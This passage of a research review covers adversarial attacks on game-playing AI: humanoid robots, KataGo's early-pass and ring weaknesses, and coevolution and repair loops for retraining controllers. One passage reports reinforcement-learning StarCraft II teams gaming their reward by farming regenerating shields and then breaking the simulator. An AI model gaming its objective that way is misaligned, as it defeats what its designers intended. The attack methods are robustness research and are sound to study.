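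To check whether any strange opponent would have had the same effect, Gleave and colleagues tested one opponent that moved at random and one that did not move at all. In the running and sumo games, each won less than 1% of the time, so training had found postures that were especially harmful, not just unfamiliar. In the penalty shootout, however, they won between 30% and 50% of the time in some pairings. A goalkeeper can win that game just because the kicker misses, so some of the trained goalkeeper's wins may have come from misses it did not cause.

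Gleave and colleagues also recorded the 128 numbers produced by each target network's two hidden layers at every step. They fitted a statistical model to the values recorded against an ordinary opponent, then used it to measure how likely the values recorded against other opponents were. The attacker produced the least likely values, which fits the idea that it pushed the network into unfamiliar situations.

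But the random opponent produced values that were only slightly more likely, and it almost never won at running or sumo. In humanoid sumo, some ordinary opponents produced values as unlikely as the random opponent's. So unusual internal activity can show that a state is unfamiliar without showing why the target lost.

The attack was much weaker in sumo when four-legged robots replaced the humanoids. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a target is easier to confuse when the attacker controls more of the target's input. A humanoid's joints supply 24 numbers to that input, compared with 15 for a four-legged robot. But a four-legged robot is also harder to knock off balance, so the comparison does not show that the smaller input weakened the attack.

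### KataGo's early pass

In the first attack on KataGo, the program passed too early and lost on the scoring rules. The cause was simple, and Wang and colleagues could test it directly. In 250 games without search, KataGo passed and lost 247 times, and won the three games in which it did not pass. After its last move, its network always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%, although it won only 1.2% of the games. On average, it predicted a win by 134.5 points when it was one move away from losing by about 86.

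Once Wang and colleagues barred KataGo from passing early, the attacker lost all 1,600 games, which confirmed that these passes had caused KataGo's previous losses. The attacker's own network predicted the results of these games almost perfectly, so neural networks can judge such positions. Wang and colleagues suspect that KataGo had never seen games like these in self-play.

The repair introduced a new fault. Sometimes whichever player moves first in part of the board loses stones. The correct choice is then to pass, but the new rule often forbade this. Another attacker, trained starting from the weights of an early KataGo network, learned to set up these standoffs. It consistently beat the repaired version but lost to the original, with the rule switched off, so its wins exposed a weakness in the hand-written rule, not in KataGo's network.

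### The ring attack, by search effort

The second successful attack on KataGo, which Wang and colleagues call the cyclic attack, did not depend on passing. To capture a group of connected stones in Go, a player must fill its liberties, the empty points next to it. The attacker begins with a small group that looks dead, and KataGo surrounds it with stones that join into a ring. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring from outside and captures it, usually winning the game.

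The attacker used 600 search steps per move throughout. Its win rate fell as KataGo searched more:

| KataGo's search steps per move | Passing rule | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | on | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | on | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | off | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | off | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | off | 50 | 72% |

The third row rules out the passing rule as the cause, because the attacker did just as well without it. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays like a weak professional without search and is already stronger than any human when it searches a few hundred steps. Ten million steps take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. With only 50 games at each of the two highest settings, the 95% intervals are about 69% to 90% and 58% to 83%, so the difference between them could be due to chance.

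More search corrects some of the errors, but not all. For each of ten games that KataGo lost using 1,600 search steps, a Go expert identified the last position from which it could still have won. With 500,000 steps, KataGo ranked a winning move first in eight of the ten positions. Wang and colleagues then gave it a billion steps on each of five positions from games it had lost using a million, and it still chose a losing move every time.

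### What KataGo gets wrong about rings

For most of a typical game that it loses, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often collapses only one move before the attacker captures the ring. In one game that Wang and colleagues analyse, until move 189 KataGo could still have saved its ring and won by a huge margin. They judge that a person with a few months' experience might have found the saving move.

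To test whether the ring itself was responsible, researchers made pairs of boards that differed by only one or two stones, so that one had a complete ring and the other a broken one. The change did not affect who was ahead, the best next move or the safety of any group. In two of these pairs, many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently. This is the most direct evidence that KataGo misjudges the pattern, because the ring was almost the only thing that changed.

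David Wu, who created KataGo, has suggested an explanation. The network may count a group's liberties by passing information from each stone to its neighbours. In a ring-shaped group, that information returns to where it started, and the network may have no mechanism for excluding liberties it has already counted. It could then count three liberties as six or nine and evaluate the group as safe.

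Wang and colleagues looked for the error inside the network by comparing its activations on the paired boards. Each layer produces 256 board-sized grids of numbers, called channels. At layer 26, two or three channels changed across the whole board when the ring was broken. The same channels differed between the attacked network and a later version that had trained on ring positions. Moving a stone had no such effect when the ring was already broken on both boards, so the channels were responding to the ring rather than to any small change.

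The comparison does not show where the error starts. Other differences between the two versions of the network became pronounced from about layer 21, so layer 26 may only reflect an earlier mistake. Wang and colleagues also did not alter the channels to see whether KataGo would then play correctly, which would be a stronger test of whether the channels cause the error.

Explaining failures from a network's internal activity is also unreliable in other settings. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) gave a language model a record of the features active inside a robot controller and asked what had gone wrong. In one test, 75% of its answers matched the record, but it named the right type of failure in only 33% of the detected cases. A simple mechanical reading of the record did about as well, at 36%. The record had no usable information for telling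 the types of failure apart, so a better explanation of it would not have helped.

### Other Go programs and a human attacker

The ring attacker had trained only against KataGo, and it still predicted KataGo's replies when it played other programs. Even so, it won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). Wang and colleagues ran both programs at settings they expected to be superhuman. A player of the attacker's general strength should almost never beat either program at those settings.

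Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, then studied the attacker's games and carried out the attack without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, which ran a version of KataGo set up by someone outside the team. It was the strongest program available on the KGS Go server at the time. Pelrine won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would normally make a professional unbeatable. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when they used 100,000 search steps per move. Other people have since used the attack against several more programs.

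The human wins rule out predictable play as the main cause, because a person cannot reproduce the exact sequence of moves the attacker had learned, and each game took a different course. The wins also show that the weakness was more widespread than the attacker's low win rates against other programs suggested. The attacker transferred poorly because it kept choosing moves suited to KataGo's replies, while a person who understood the idea could adapt to each opponent.

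All these programs used convolutional networks, in which each layer combines information from neighbouring points. KataGo's developer proposed that such a network learns a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that the rule fails for large groups. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* by training a Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimate that the program plays as well as the best humans when it uses 32,768 search steps.

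The original attacker won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 steps. After further training against the transformer, it won 78% at 65,536 steps. The weakness therefore does not require convolution. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely remaining cause, because an opponent with the same weakness never exploits it. They do not rule out a more general problem with deep learning, or the possibility that a much deeper transformer would avoid the error.

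### Would evolution find the same flaws?

Reinforcement learning produced both the humanoid attackers and the KataGo attackers. None of the studies repeated these attacks with evolution, but the training records give some idea of how hard that would be.

Evolution could plausibly find the humanoid attack. The attack's reward was a single result at the end of each contest, which is all evolution needs, and falling into a harmful posture takes less control than running or kicking. However, random opponents won less than 1% of the running contests, so most of a first generation would score zero. A fitness function that also measured how far the runner got would let the search rank these candidates. Evolution would probably also need more than 20 million steps. If a contest lasts 500 steps, that is 40,000 contests, enough for only 20 generations of 100 candidates playing 20 contests each.

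Evolution could also start from the early-pass attack. A script that placed stones at random near the edge won 45% of games as White against KataGo without search, mostly because White receives bonus points for moving second. An earlier version of KataGo, also without search, lost every game to a player choosing random legal moves. Candidates would therefore win some games from the beginning. The reinforcement-learning attacker needed about 92,000 games.

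The ring attack would be much harder to evolve. The reinforcement-learning attacker used a tree search that queried KataGo's network, and it learned from details of lost games, such as which player ended up owning each point. Evolution with a win-or-lose score would get neither kind of guidance. The attack also takes more than 100 moves to prepare, and the scripted attacks almost never beat the version of KataGo with the passing rule. The number of games is not the main obstacle, since the million or so used in reinforcement learning would allow roughly 500 generations of 100 candidates playing 20 games each.

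The attacker went through intermediate steps, however. Partway through training, it won by capturing large groups with few liberties, many of which were not rings. This worked against KataGo without search but almost never against KataGo with 4,096 steps of search. The attacker later concentrated on rings, and then learned to hide the danger for more moves. An evolutionary search against gradually stronger versions of KataGo might follow a similar path. Evolving board positions would be easier still, with a fitness function that rewards large changes in evaluation when one stone moves.

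The choice between evolution and reinforcement learning seems to matter less when the fault is in the rules or the simulator. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports many examples from reinforcement learning that resemble the older evolutionary ones. In StarCraft II battles, learned teams were rewarded for damaging enemy shields, so they let the shields regenerate and damaged them again instead of destroying the enemy. After the designers removed this exploit, the teams found a way to break the simulator. Both methods tend to find, early in the search, any shortcut that raises the score.

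### Does it matter that amateurs beat the attacker?

One objection to the Go results is that the attackers are poor players. A novice on Wang and colleagues' team beat both kinds of KataGo attacker. The ring attacker played more than 2,300 games on a public server and ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's grade. The argument is that if it can't beat ordinary people, its wins show a quirk of one program and little about who plays Go well. Ma and colleagues describe such attackers as highly targeted, because they give up general ability to exploit one opponent.

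The attack is meant to measure the target's worst case, and the attacker's results against other opponents don't affect that measurement. Its poor results against them even help rule out the possibility that it simply plays better than KataGo.

Someone who wants a strong practice partner cares mainly about KataGo's average performance against ordinary players, which is excellent, but someone whose opponents can study the program and choose their strategy needs to know its worst case. Gleave (2020), in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, points out that the humanoid targets did well against both ordinary and random opponents, and that a person would have struggled to find the worst case by hand because the attackers do not look like dangerous opponents.

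The objection is right that a losing line alone proves little, since perfect play in Go is out of reach and every program has such lines. A weakness is more serious if it is easy to find, works in many positions and persists when the program searches more. Tseng and colleagues call a program "human robust" if no opponent can make it commit a losing blunder that a human would avoid. KataGo failed that test, and later attempts to train the weakness away did not fully succeed. Go players had used and studied the program since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited either of its two weaknesses before their attackers did.

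## Training the controller against evolved attackers

The obvious way to fix a beaten controller is to add the winning attackers to its training. The retrained controller will usually beat those attackers, but it may have learned to beat only them and still have the weakness they exposed.

### The repair loop

The researcher retrains the controller on games against the attackers, mixed with enough ordinary games that it still plays well against normal opponents. The researcher then freezes the controller again and evolves new attackers against it from a random starting population. If the new attackers win, the researcher adds them to the training games and repeats the process.

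Rerunning the old attackers tests only whether the retraining worked as intended, because training rewarded the controller for beating those attackers. For example, a pursuer that lost to the move list R L L R L D R L and was retrained against that list alone could simply memorise a reply to each of the eight moves. It would then catch that runner every time, but a runner who started with L instead of R might escape as easily as before.

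*Rethinking Adversarial Policies* (Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) warns that a controller retrained against one attacker can overfit to it and do worse against others, as Gleave and colleagues had already observed.

The new search should run for at least as many games as the one that beat the original controller. A second search that starts from the old attackers will probably need fewer games to find a variation on the old attack, but a random start has a better chance of finding a different weakness.

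### How coevolution goes wrong

If both sides keep adapting to each other, as Hillis's sorting networks and parasites did, the repair loop becomes coevolution, which can fail in several ways.

**Cycling** happens when each side adapts only to the other's latest strategy. Suppose a controller mostly plays rock. The attacker evolves to play paper, and retraining moves the controller to scissors. The attacker then switches to rock, the controller to paper, the attacker to scissors, and the controller back to rock. Every round of training succeeds against the current attacker, but the controller returns to its original strategy.

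**Forgetting** is the loss of a skill that current opponents do not test. If attackers stop using a trick because the controller can counter it, later training no longer rewards the defence, so the controller may lose it and the trick may work again.

**Collapse** happens when one side becomes so strong that it wins every game. Selection then stalls on both sides, because the winners all score the same and so do the losers. Using weaker opponents or scoring games by margin can restore the differences between candidates' scores.

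The standard remedy for cycling and forgetting is a hall of fame, a store of the best players from past generations. Each new candidate plays some of them in addition to, or instead of, current opponents. In the example, a full cycle would put paper, rock and scissors in the attackers' hall of fame. Every strategy averages zero against an equal mix of the three, so the controller would no longer gain by swinging between extremes, but it also wouldn't gain by moving to the safe equal mixture.

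Testing candidates against a hall of fame takes more games than testing them against a single opponent. If 100 candidates each play 20 games per opponent, a generation needs 2,000 games with one opponent and 20,000 with ten.

It is also not always the best choice. In *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*, Quick, Nilsen and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of training a wind-farm controller against an adversary that falsified its sensor readings. The task was not a game, but both sides were neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. In the first method, each controller trained only against the latest adversary. In the second, it trained against a random draw from all earlier ones. In the third, both sides learned at the same time.

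When both sides learned together, the adversary came to dominate. Training against all earlier adversaries gave the best results with accurate or ordinarily noisy sensors in nearly every round. Training against only the latest adversary caused obvious forgetting, and the round 9 controller could no longer cope with accurate readings. But this method also produced the most robust controller. Its worst result was 8% more power than a simple baseline, while the other controllers in the final comparison lost 32% and 39% in their worst cases. It came from round 7, before the last round, so it is worth saving every version and choosing among them by cross-play.

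### Deep coevolution on Atari, 2021

In *A coevolutionary approach to deep multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Klijn and Eiben (2021) tested whether coevolution could train large networks to play from screen images. They used an evolution strategy and a genetic algorithm without crossover, each with a population of 200, on eight two-player Atari games.

The genetic algorithm kept a hall of fame of each generation's best player and scored every candidate against the latest three. The evolution strategy scored its variations against a single parent. Each pair played twice, swapping sides between games, because one side often has an advantage. Training used 200 million game frames, or about 160 generations of the genetic algorithm and 500 of the evolution strategy.

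Klijn and Eiben then compared the evolved players with Ape-X DQN, a version of DQN that gathers experience from many copies of the game at once. The table gives each method's average score against a player that chooses random actions:

| Game | Evolution strategy | Genetic algorithm | Ape-X DQN | Random player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joust | 5,362 | 4,910 | 3,846 | 3,951 |
| Combat Plane | 2.5 | 1.8 | −2.0 | 0.0 |
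| Basketball Pong | 0.0 | 2.1 | about 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Space War | 1.8 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| Combat Tank | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Pong | 17.6 | 15.8 | 20.5 | 0.0 |
| Tennis | 6.9 | −20.2 | 22.5 | −3.6 |
| Boxing | 0.7 | 1.0 | 80.0 | 0.0 |

At least one evolved player outscored Ape-X DQN in five of the eight games, but some margins were tiny. The methods never played each other, and a player that beats a random opponent by a wider margin can still lose the direct match. The Ape-X DQN scores also came from an earlier study that used only 80 million frames.

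Coevolution sometimes settled into a stalemate. In Pong, both players held their paddles still at the same height while the ball bounced between them. In Boxing and Combat Tank, neither player moved, so neither lost points. Larger mutations broke most of these stalemates, but the evolution strategy never escaped the ones in Boxing and Combat Tank.

Klijn and Eiben showed that coevolution can train a network from pixels. They tested the resulting players only against random play, so the experiment does not show whether those players are hard to exploit.

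### GAME: evolving both sides in turn

A hall of fame preserves old opponents, but they may all play alike. *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites* (Anne, Syrkis and colleagues, 2025) combines coevolution with quality-diversity search to expose each side to many different strategies. Its algorithm, GAME, evolves one side while the other stays frozen, then swaps their roles.

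The main test was a battle game called Parabellum. Each side has 160 units: 32 each of spearmen, archers, cavalry, healers and grenadiers. Each side uses one behaviour tree, rather than a neural network, to control all its units. A side's fitness is the health its opponents lose.

A run works as follows:

1. GAME generates 100 random Blue trees as the first opponents.
2. It evolves Red trees for 100,000 battles. Each Blue opponent has its own archive, with room for 25 Red trees that behave differently. A new Red tree fights one randomly chosen opponent and competes for a place in that opponent's archive.
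3. It sorts all the stored Red trees into 100 groups by behaviour and selects the best tree from each group.
4. These 100 Red trees become the frozen opponents, and GAME evolves Blue trees against them in the same way.

Without the separate archives, a tree that easily beat a weak opponent could displace one that narrowly beat a strong opponent. GAME compares behaviour by passing frames from a video of each battle through CLIP, a neural network that turns images into lists of numbers, so the designer does not have to choose which features of behaviour to track.

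When a side's turn comes again, GAME tests the 100 trees selected on that side's last turn against the 100 new opponents and uses the results as the first entries in the archives.

Each run lasted 20 generations, or two million battles. Anne and colleagues then held a tournament in which each of the run's 1,000 selected Red trees fought each of its 1,000 selected Blue trees, for a total of one million battles. Trees from distant generations therefore fought each other, which is necessary for detecting cycling and forgetting.

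### What the GAME ablations showed

Anne and colleagues ran seven versions of GAME three times each and entered the ten best trees from each side of each run into another tournament. The standard version's trees were significantly stronger than those of every other version except one, which kept only the best tree against each opponent. That version did as well in some runs, but its results varied the most, and by the end it had almost stopped producing new strategies.

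Ignoring fitness and rewarding only new behaviour gave slightly more variety but weaker trees. Comparing behaviours by the units' positions or by two hand-chosen measures, instead of by video, reduced both variety and strength.

Favouring smaller trees also made the players weaker. Anne and colleagues suggest that some branches have no effect when they first appear but become useful after later mutations, so pruning them can prevent later improvements. An attacker evolved with a preference for short, readable trees may therefore be weaker than one evolved without it.

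The search produced more new trees when each generation started without the carried-over results. Anne and colleagues counted a tree as new if it ranked its opponents in an order not seen in the previous generation. About 90% of trees were new throughout the runs without carried-over results, while the share in the standard version fell from 80% to 60%. But the trees evolved without carried-over results fought less well.

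### An arms race, and a check on the seed

In one of the three standard runs, the share of Red trees with an instruction to attack the weakest enemy archer rose from 0% at the start to 40% in generation 16. Over the same period, the share of Blue trees with an instruction to heal a random archer rose from 1% to 30%. Archers deal a lot of damage but die easily, so healing them is a sensible response.

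Neither instruction became common in the other two runs. This supports the view that each side was responding to the other, but it is only one case. Removing the healing instruction from the Blue trees and replaying the battles would have shown whether it countered the attack.

Every battle used the same random seed, so the trees could have adapted to that seed's chance events. To check, Anne and colleagues replayed one run's tournament with a different seed. Individual scores changed, but the rankings hardly did. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical, was 0.963 for Red and 0.961 for Blue. This test covered only one run and one new seed, but it makes large-scale memorising of chance events unlikely.

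### Why a weak opponent makes weak attackers

Anne and colleagues also compared GAME with searches that evolved only one side. In a wrestling game, each player is a soft robot made from a five-by-five grid of blocks, and its score is the share of time it spends closer to the centre than its opponent. Robots evolved against fixed random opponents were more varied than GAME's but significantly weaker. Once a robot could reach the centre before a slow opponent, getting faster did not raise its score.

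In a simulator of the card game Hearthstone, GAME and ordinary MAP-Elites evolved decks for a simple hand-written program to play. GAME's decks were significantly stronger in seven of ten comparisons and about as strong in the other three. GAME's decks also did about as well as the MAP-Elites decks against the starting decks, even though only MAP-Elites had evolved its decks against those opponents.

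Attackers evolved against the original, weak controller may be of little use for training a better one, so the researcher needs to evolve new attackers as the controller improves. It is unknown whether GAME's advantage would carry over to neural controllers, and Anne and colleagues name evolving neural networks as a next step.

### Evolved attackers for cooperative teams

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used an evolving population of attackers to retrain neural controllers in *Robust Multi-Agent Coordination via Evolutionary Generation of Auxiliary Adversarial Attackers*. The controllers were teams in StarCraft II battles, trained with QMIX against the game's built-in opponent.

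The attacker in this case interferes with the team's own actions instead of playing as an opponent. It chooses which member to disrupt and when, and that member then takes the action its own network rates lowest. The attacker can do this only a fixed number of times per battle, usually four to eight, because unlimited interference would make the battle impossible to win.

The ROMANCE method keeps an archive of attackers. In each generation, it selects those that harm the team most and changes them slightly, using reinforcement learning instead of ordinary mutation. The learning rewards harm to the team and differences between attackers. A changed attacker joins the archive if it behaves differently enough from the most similar one already there. Otherwise, the method keeps one of the two at random. When the archive is full, the method removes the oldest attacker. The team and the attackers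 train in turn, and the archive helps prevent the team from forgetting earlier attacks.

Yuan and colleagues compared ROMANCE with ordinary training and three other defences. The table shows the teams' win rates, averaged over six maps:

| Training | No attack | Random disruption | Unseen evolved attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary QMIX | 95% | 75% | 32% |
| With random disruption | 96% | 76% | 53% |
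| With one learning attacker | 87% | 69% | 58% |
| With a population of learning attackers | 94% | 80% | 70% |
| ROMANCE | 96% | 83% | 83% |

Training against one attacker helped against the unseen attackers but lowered the win rate in ordinary battles. Training with ROMANCE did not lower that rate on average. ROMANCE also performed better under more disruption than it had trained for. On one map, a ROMANCE team trained with eight disruptions per battle won 41.5% of battles with 14 disruptions, compared with 2.8% for ordinary QMIX.

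The unseen attackers came from separate runs of ROMANCE, so they were new to every team but similar in kind to those the ROMANCE team had trained against. This probably favoured the ROMANCE team. The attackers also had not evolved against the finished team. A new search against a frozen copy of that team would have been a harder test.

*Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses ROMANCE as a baseline. However, *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found a gap in defences built around attacks on one team member at a time. Teams that had learned to compensate for a single disrupted member were vulnerable to an attack that first disrupts one member and then the teammates who come to help.

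### A defence with a proof

Liu and colleagues proved that one form of adversarial training approaches the most robust strategy possible. Their method uses reinforcement learning, but its central idea, that the attacker should adapt much faster than the controller, also applies to evolution.

If both sides learn at the same speed, they can cycle through the same strategies as each adapts to the other. In the first version of the method, the attacker instead finds a best response to the current controller. The controller then takes one small step to improve against it, and the attacker finds a new best response. The second version avoids this computationally demanding search by training both sides continuously, with much larger steps for the attacker so that it stays close to a best response.

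For any chosen margin δ, the theorem guarantees that after enough rounds

average exploitability of the controllers ≤ lowest possible exploitability + δ

The number of rounds needed grows polynomially with 1/δ and with the numbers of states and actions. The guarantee applies to the average over training, so the method picks its final controller at random from the versions it produced.

The proof makes two assumptions that matter in practice. It assumes that each strategy is a table with a separate probability for every action in every state, whereas changing one weight in a neural network alters its play in many states at once. It also assumes that the starting positions cover the states that matter well enough for the learner to find them without long exploration. The required steps can also be tiny. In the second version, the attacker's step size is proportional to δ⁴ and the controller's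 to δ⁸. With equal constants and δ = 0.1, the attacker's steps would be 10,000 times as large as the controller's.

In Kuhn poker, a tiny game where the best response can be computed exactly, the first version learned fastest and left the controller least exploitable. In simulated sumo between robots, Liu and colleagues trained new attackers against the finished networks. These attackers did worse against the network trained with two learning speeds than against networks trained by self-play, by fictitious play or at a single speed. This supports using the method with neural networks, although the proof's guarantee does not cover them.

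An evolutionary version could run many generations of attackers between small updates to the controller. The main obstacle would then be the number of games, especially if the controller chooses moves slowly.

### Three attempts to repair a Go program

The hardest test of such defences so far was in Go, where Tseng and colleagues attacked three kinds of defended network. They trained all their attackers by reinforcement learning, not evolution, using the method that produced the original ring attack on KataGo.

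KataGo's developer introduced the first defence in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of self-play games from hand-written positions that contained rings, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The resulting networks defended well against the original attacker, but new attackers still beat them, including one that won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 search steps per move.

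Another attacker exploited a weakness unrelated to rings by setting up a position in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason and then needed to capture one back. A rule against repeating earlier board positions made the recapture illegal, and one of the attacker's dead groups came back to life. This "gift" attack won 91% of games at 512 steps but worked less well when KataGo searched more.

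In February 2024, the developer added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the ring attacker's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker's from 91% to 0%. But Tseng and colleagues trained another attacker, which made larger, longer rings and won 75% of games at 4,096 steps. Testing with only the first two attackers would have missed this weakness.

The second defence repeated the whole repair loop nine times. In each round, the network played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. It learned to beat each attacker in more than 95% of games at 256 steps. A new attacker then trained against the improved network, starting from the previous attacker.

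The ninth attacker still won 59% of games against the final network at 4,096 steps. Tseng and colleagues also trained a separate attacker from an early version that had not yet learned to use rings, and it still developed a ring attack. The defensive training also weakened the network in ordinary play. At 4,096 steps each, the original undefended network won 66% of its games against the final one.

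The third defence was the transformer network described earlier, which also lost to a ring attack. The table gives the main results. The last column compares the computation used to train the attacker, including the earlier attackers it started from, with that used to train its target:

| Defended network | New attacker | Target's search steps | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
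| KataGo, May 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine repair rounds | ninth attacker | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine repair rounds | ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
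| Nine repair rounds | separately trained | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Transformer | ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The transformer's figure is high because its own training was short.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested a network that combines convolutional and transformer blocks. This design cut the success rate of the known ring attack from 70.44% to 23.91% and raised the accuracy of ladder predictions from 59.15% to 80.01%. The study left other adversarial strategies to future work. KataGo's networks had also beaten the known attack, but new attacks then succeeded against them.

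### Does repair narrow the set of attacks or only move it?

A new attacker that beats a repaired controller could be using a weakness the repair created or one it failed to remove. Playing the new attacker against the old controller helps distinguish the two. If the attacker also beats the old controller, the weakness was probably present from the start.

In Go, most of the evidence suggests that old weaknesses survived. The larger-ring attacker started from the attacker that had beaten the May 2023 network and trained further against the May 2024 network. It never trained against the December 2023 network, but at 65,536 steps it beat that network in 35% of games, compared with 27% for the ring attacker trained to beat it. In the nine-round experiment, attackers generally beat all the earlier versions of the network as well as their own target. The attack on KataGo's hand-written passing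 rule is a counterexample, since it failed when the rule was switched off.

Retraining therefore narrowed the set of attacks by removing the forms it had covered. The ring attacker trained against the December 2023 network built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that fewer shapes still worked. But the network did not learn the defense that a human can use against all these rings, which is to capture the small group inside before the ring is captured.

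The computation needed to find a new attack is a rough measure of progress, and repair increased it mainly when the network searched deeply. The original attacker needed 2,223 days on one graphics processor and won 97% of games at 4,096 search steps. The ninth attacker in the repair experiment needed 7,337 days, including all its earlier rounds, and won 59%. The separately trained attacker won only 4% at 4,096 steps after 1,401 days. At 256 steps, however, it was winning more than 60% after about 500 days, sooner than the original attacker had learned to beat the undefended network.

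A failed attack can also make a repair look better than it is. In the nine-round experiment, the attackers from rounds 5, 6 and 8 did poorly against their targets, so those three targets seemed much safer than the other networks. The ninth attacker beat them all, even when they searched deeply. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier attackers had got stuck during training.

They suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work, because defending against any one fixed attack takes little computation. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them, so a more efficient search would allow many more rounds. In the meantime, the computation needed to find an attack offers only limited protection. A human expert reproduced several of the new attacks by hand, so once one person has found an attack, others may be able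 to use it without repeating the search.
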